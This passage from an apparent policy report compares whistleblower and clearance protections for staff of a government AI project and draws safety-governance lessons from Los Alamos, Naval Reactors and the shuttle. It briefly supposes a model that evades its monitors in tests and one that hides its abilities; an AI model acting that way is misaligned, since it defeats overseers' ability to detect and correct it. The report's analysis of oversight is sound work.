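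A new employment category weakens these rights. In February 2026 OPM issued the final rule for Schedule Policy/Career, which covers career staff whose work influences policy. OPM expected about 50,000 posts, roughly 2% of the federal workforce, to move into the schedule, and the president decides which ones. Employees in these posts can't appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board or take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel. Their agencies must forbid retaliation themselves, so a dismissed employee would have to complain to the agency that fired them.

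Supporters argue that managers need to be able to remove senior staff who perform badly or obstruct an elected president's policies. The concern is reasonable, but the schedule could well include the officials who decide whether a model is safe to release, though it would be less likely to include a test engineer.

Laboratory employees have no civil service appeal, but section 4712 of title 41 protects contractors' staff from retaliation for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees who face retaliation can complain to the agency's inspector general, and can take the case to a federal jury if the agency does not provide a remedy. The Energy Department's rules also protect contractor employees who refuse work they reasonably fear could cause serious injury.

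Section 4712 does not apply to work for intelligence agencies. The exemption depends on the work as well as the employer, so a Los Alamos researcher could have its protection while testing a model for the Energy Department and lose it while testing the same model for the NSA. A different law forbids retaliation against intelligence contractors who report through approved channels, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. But these contractors must rely on officials inside the government to enforce that law and cannot take their case to a jury.

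### Clearances and *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

An agency can also end a career by taking away a clearance. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance over past convictions and a drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the reasons for the denial. The board could check only matters such as whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed proper procedure.

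The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about future behaviour, which the officials responsible for the secrets are best placed to make. Deferring to them makes sense, because a judge may know little about the intelligence behind a decision, and a careless employee should not be able to keep access by filing a complaint. But it also lets a manager punish someone through a clearance decision, which courts rarely examine.

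Congress addressed this in 2014 by forbidding agencies to deny or revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, and later extended the ban to contractors' staff. An employee can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the decision. The panel can only recommend a remedy, and the law does not allow an appeal to a court.

J. Robert Oppenheimer's case shows how hard it can be to separate security concerns from dissent. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance in 1954, citing his associations and character. Its original charges had also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the Energy Department annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

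### Four people report the same hazard

In the example of the model that evades monitoring, four researchers with the same evidence would have quite different protection:

| Employee | Appeal against ordinary dismissal | Retaliation complaint goes to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career civil servant after probation | Merit Systems Protection Board | Office of Special Counsel, then the Board | the president can move some posts into Schedule Policy/Career |
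| Laboratory employee | only under the contractor's own policies | inspector general, then a federal jury | no jury for intelligence work |
| Intelligence contractor | usually none outside the company | inspectors general | no jury trial |
| Two-year appointee at a civilian agency | usually none | Office of Special Counsel, then the Board | the agency can let the appointment expire |

The civil servant has the best protection if the post stays outside Schedule Policy/Career. The same law against retaliation covers the two-year appointee, but the appointee would have trouble proving that a manager refused to renew the job because of the report. An appointee with a guaranteed job at a company, though, may have less to fear from dismissal than a civil servant with a mortgage and no other offer.

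All four could lose their clearances and could not count on a court to restore them. Terms like Berkeley Lab's, which keep someone on the payroll while the department reviews their access, would help with the immediate loss of income.

The law's phrase "substantial and specific danger" creates a further problem for AI. It clearly covers a plutonium container over its limit, but a researcher who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities may have only a few odd test results, and a manager could call the dispute a difference of opinion. The lead agency could help by putting its main testing requirements into a formal regulation, because the law also protects reports of regulatory violations. The researcher would then need to show only good reason to believe that a manager had skipped a required test.

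### Which lessons apply to AI

Some of the methods would transfer easily to an AI project because they do not depend on nuclear physics or rocketry. The project could give its safety team a separate budget, let the team's leader delay a training run, and record why it added each safeguard. It could also have an independent body test its models, much as the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research center, checks Air Force launches. The accident board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches the corporation had checked, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The rockets and customers differed, so the checks may explain only part of the gap.

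The comparison with Los Alamos and Naval Reactors fails where their safety depends on settled engineering. A criticality engineer can calculate that a container should hold no more than 2.2 litres, and an inspector can check its volume, but nobody can calculate a comparable limit for a frontier model. Tests can show that a model behaved dangerously but can't prove that it never will. A safety team with the power to demand proof of safety might therefore block every model or get used to accepting weak evidence.

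This also makes it harder to decide how many safety staff an AI project needs. Los Alamos could use a known list of operations and legal requirements to work out that it needed 17 analysts. An AI project has no such list, and its experts' knowledge goes out of date much faster. A director who began an eight-year term in December 2018 would have started before OpenAI released GPT-2 and would be leaving now. A term of four or five years might be a better compromise, with permanent deputies to preserve the project's knowledge.

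Of the three cases, the shuttle is the closest to AI development. It was an experimental vehicle, but managers treated it as routine because it kept coming back. Foam had hit the shuttle on earlier flights without destroying it, so each safe landing made the next strike seem less serious. AI developers could make the same mistake with a model that sometimes evades its monitors in tests but has not yet caused harm.

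### Discipline, secrecy and commercial pressure

The cases do not support a simple preference for open, informal research organisations. Naval Reactors has strict vetting, military ranks and heavy secrecy, and it has the best safety record of the three. Los Alamos had trouble partly because its technicians did not follow written procedures. Careful vetting can keep out people who would steal a model or ignore the rules, and staff used to discipline may be more willing to stop when an alarm sounds. But a strict organisation may also punish people who report bad news. Naval Reactors guards against this by making disagreement part of the job, and a military or intelligence lead agency would have to do the same deliberately.

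Leaving frontier AI to private laboratories would not avoid these problems. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had come second to new products. It also emerged that month that departing employees risked losing stock they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

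Owning stock can discourage employees from raising objections even without such an agreement, because a safety problem that delays a model can also lower the value of their shares. A civil servant or laboratory employee with no AI shares would not lose money this way. Government managers would still have deadlines, though. NASA's shuttle managers owned no stake in the programme, but they were under heavy pressure to launch the next part of the International Space Station on time.
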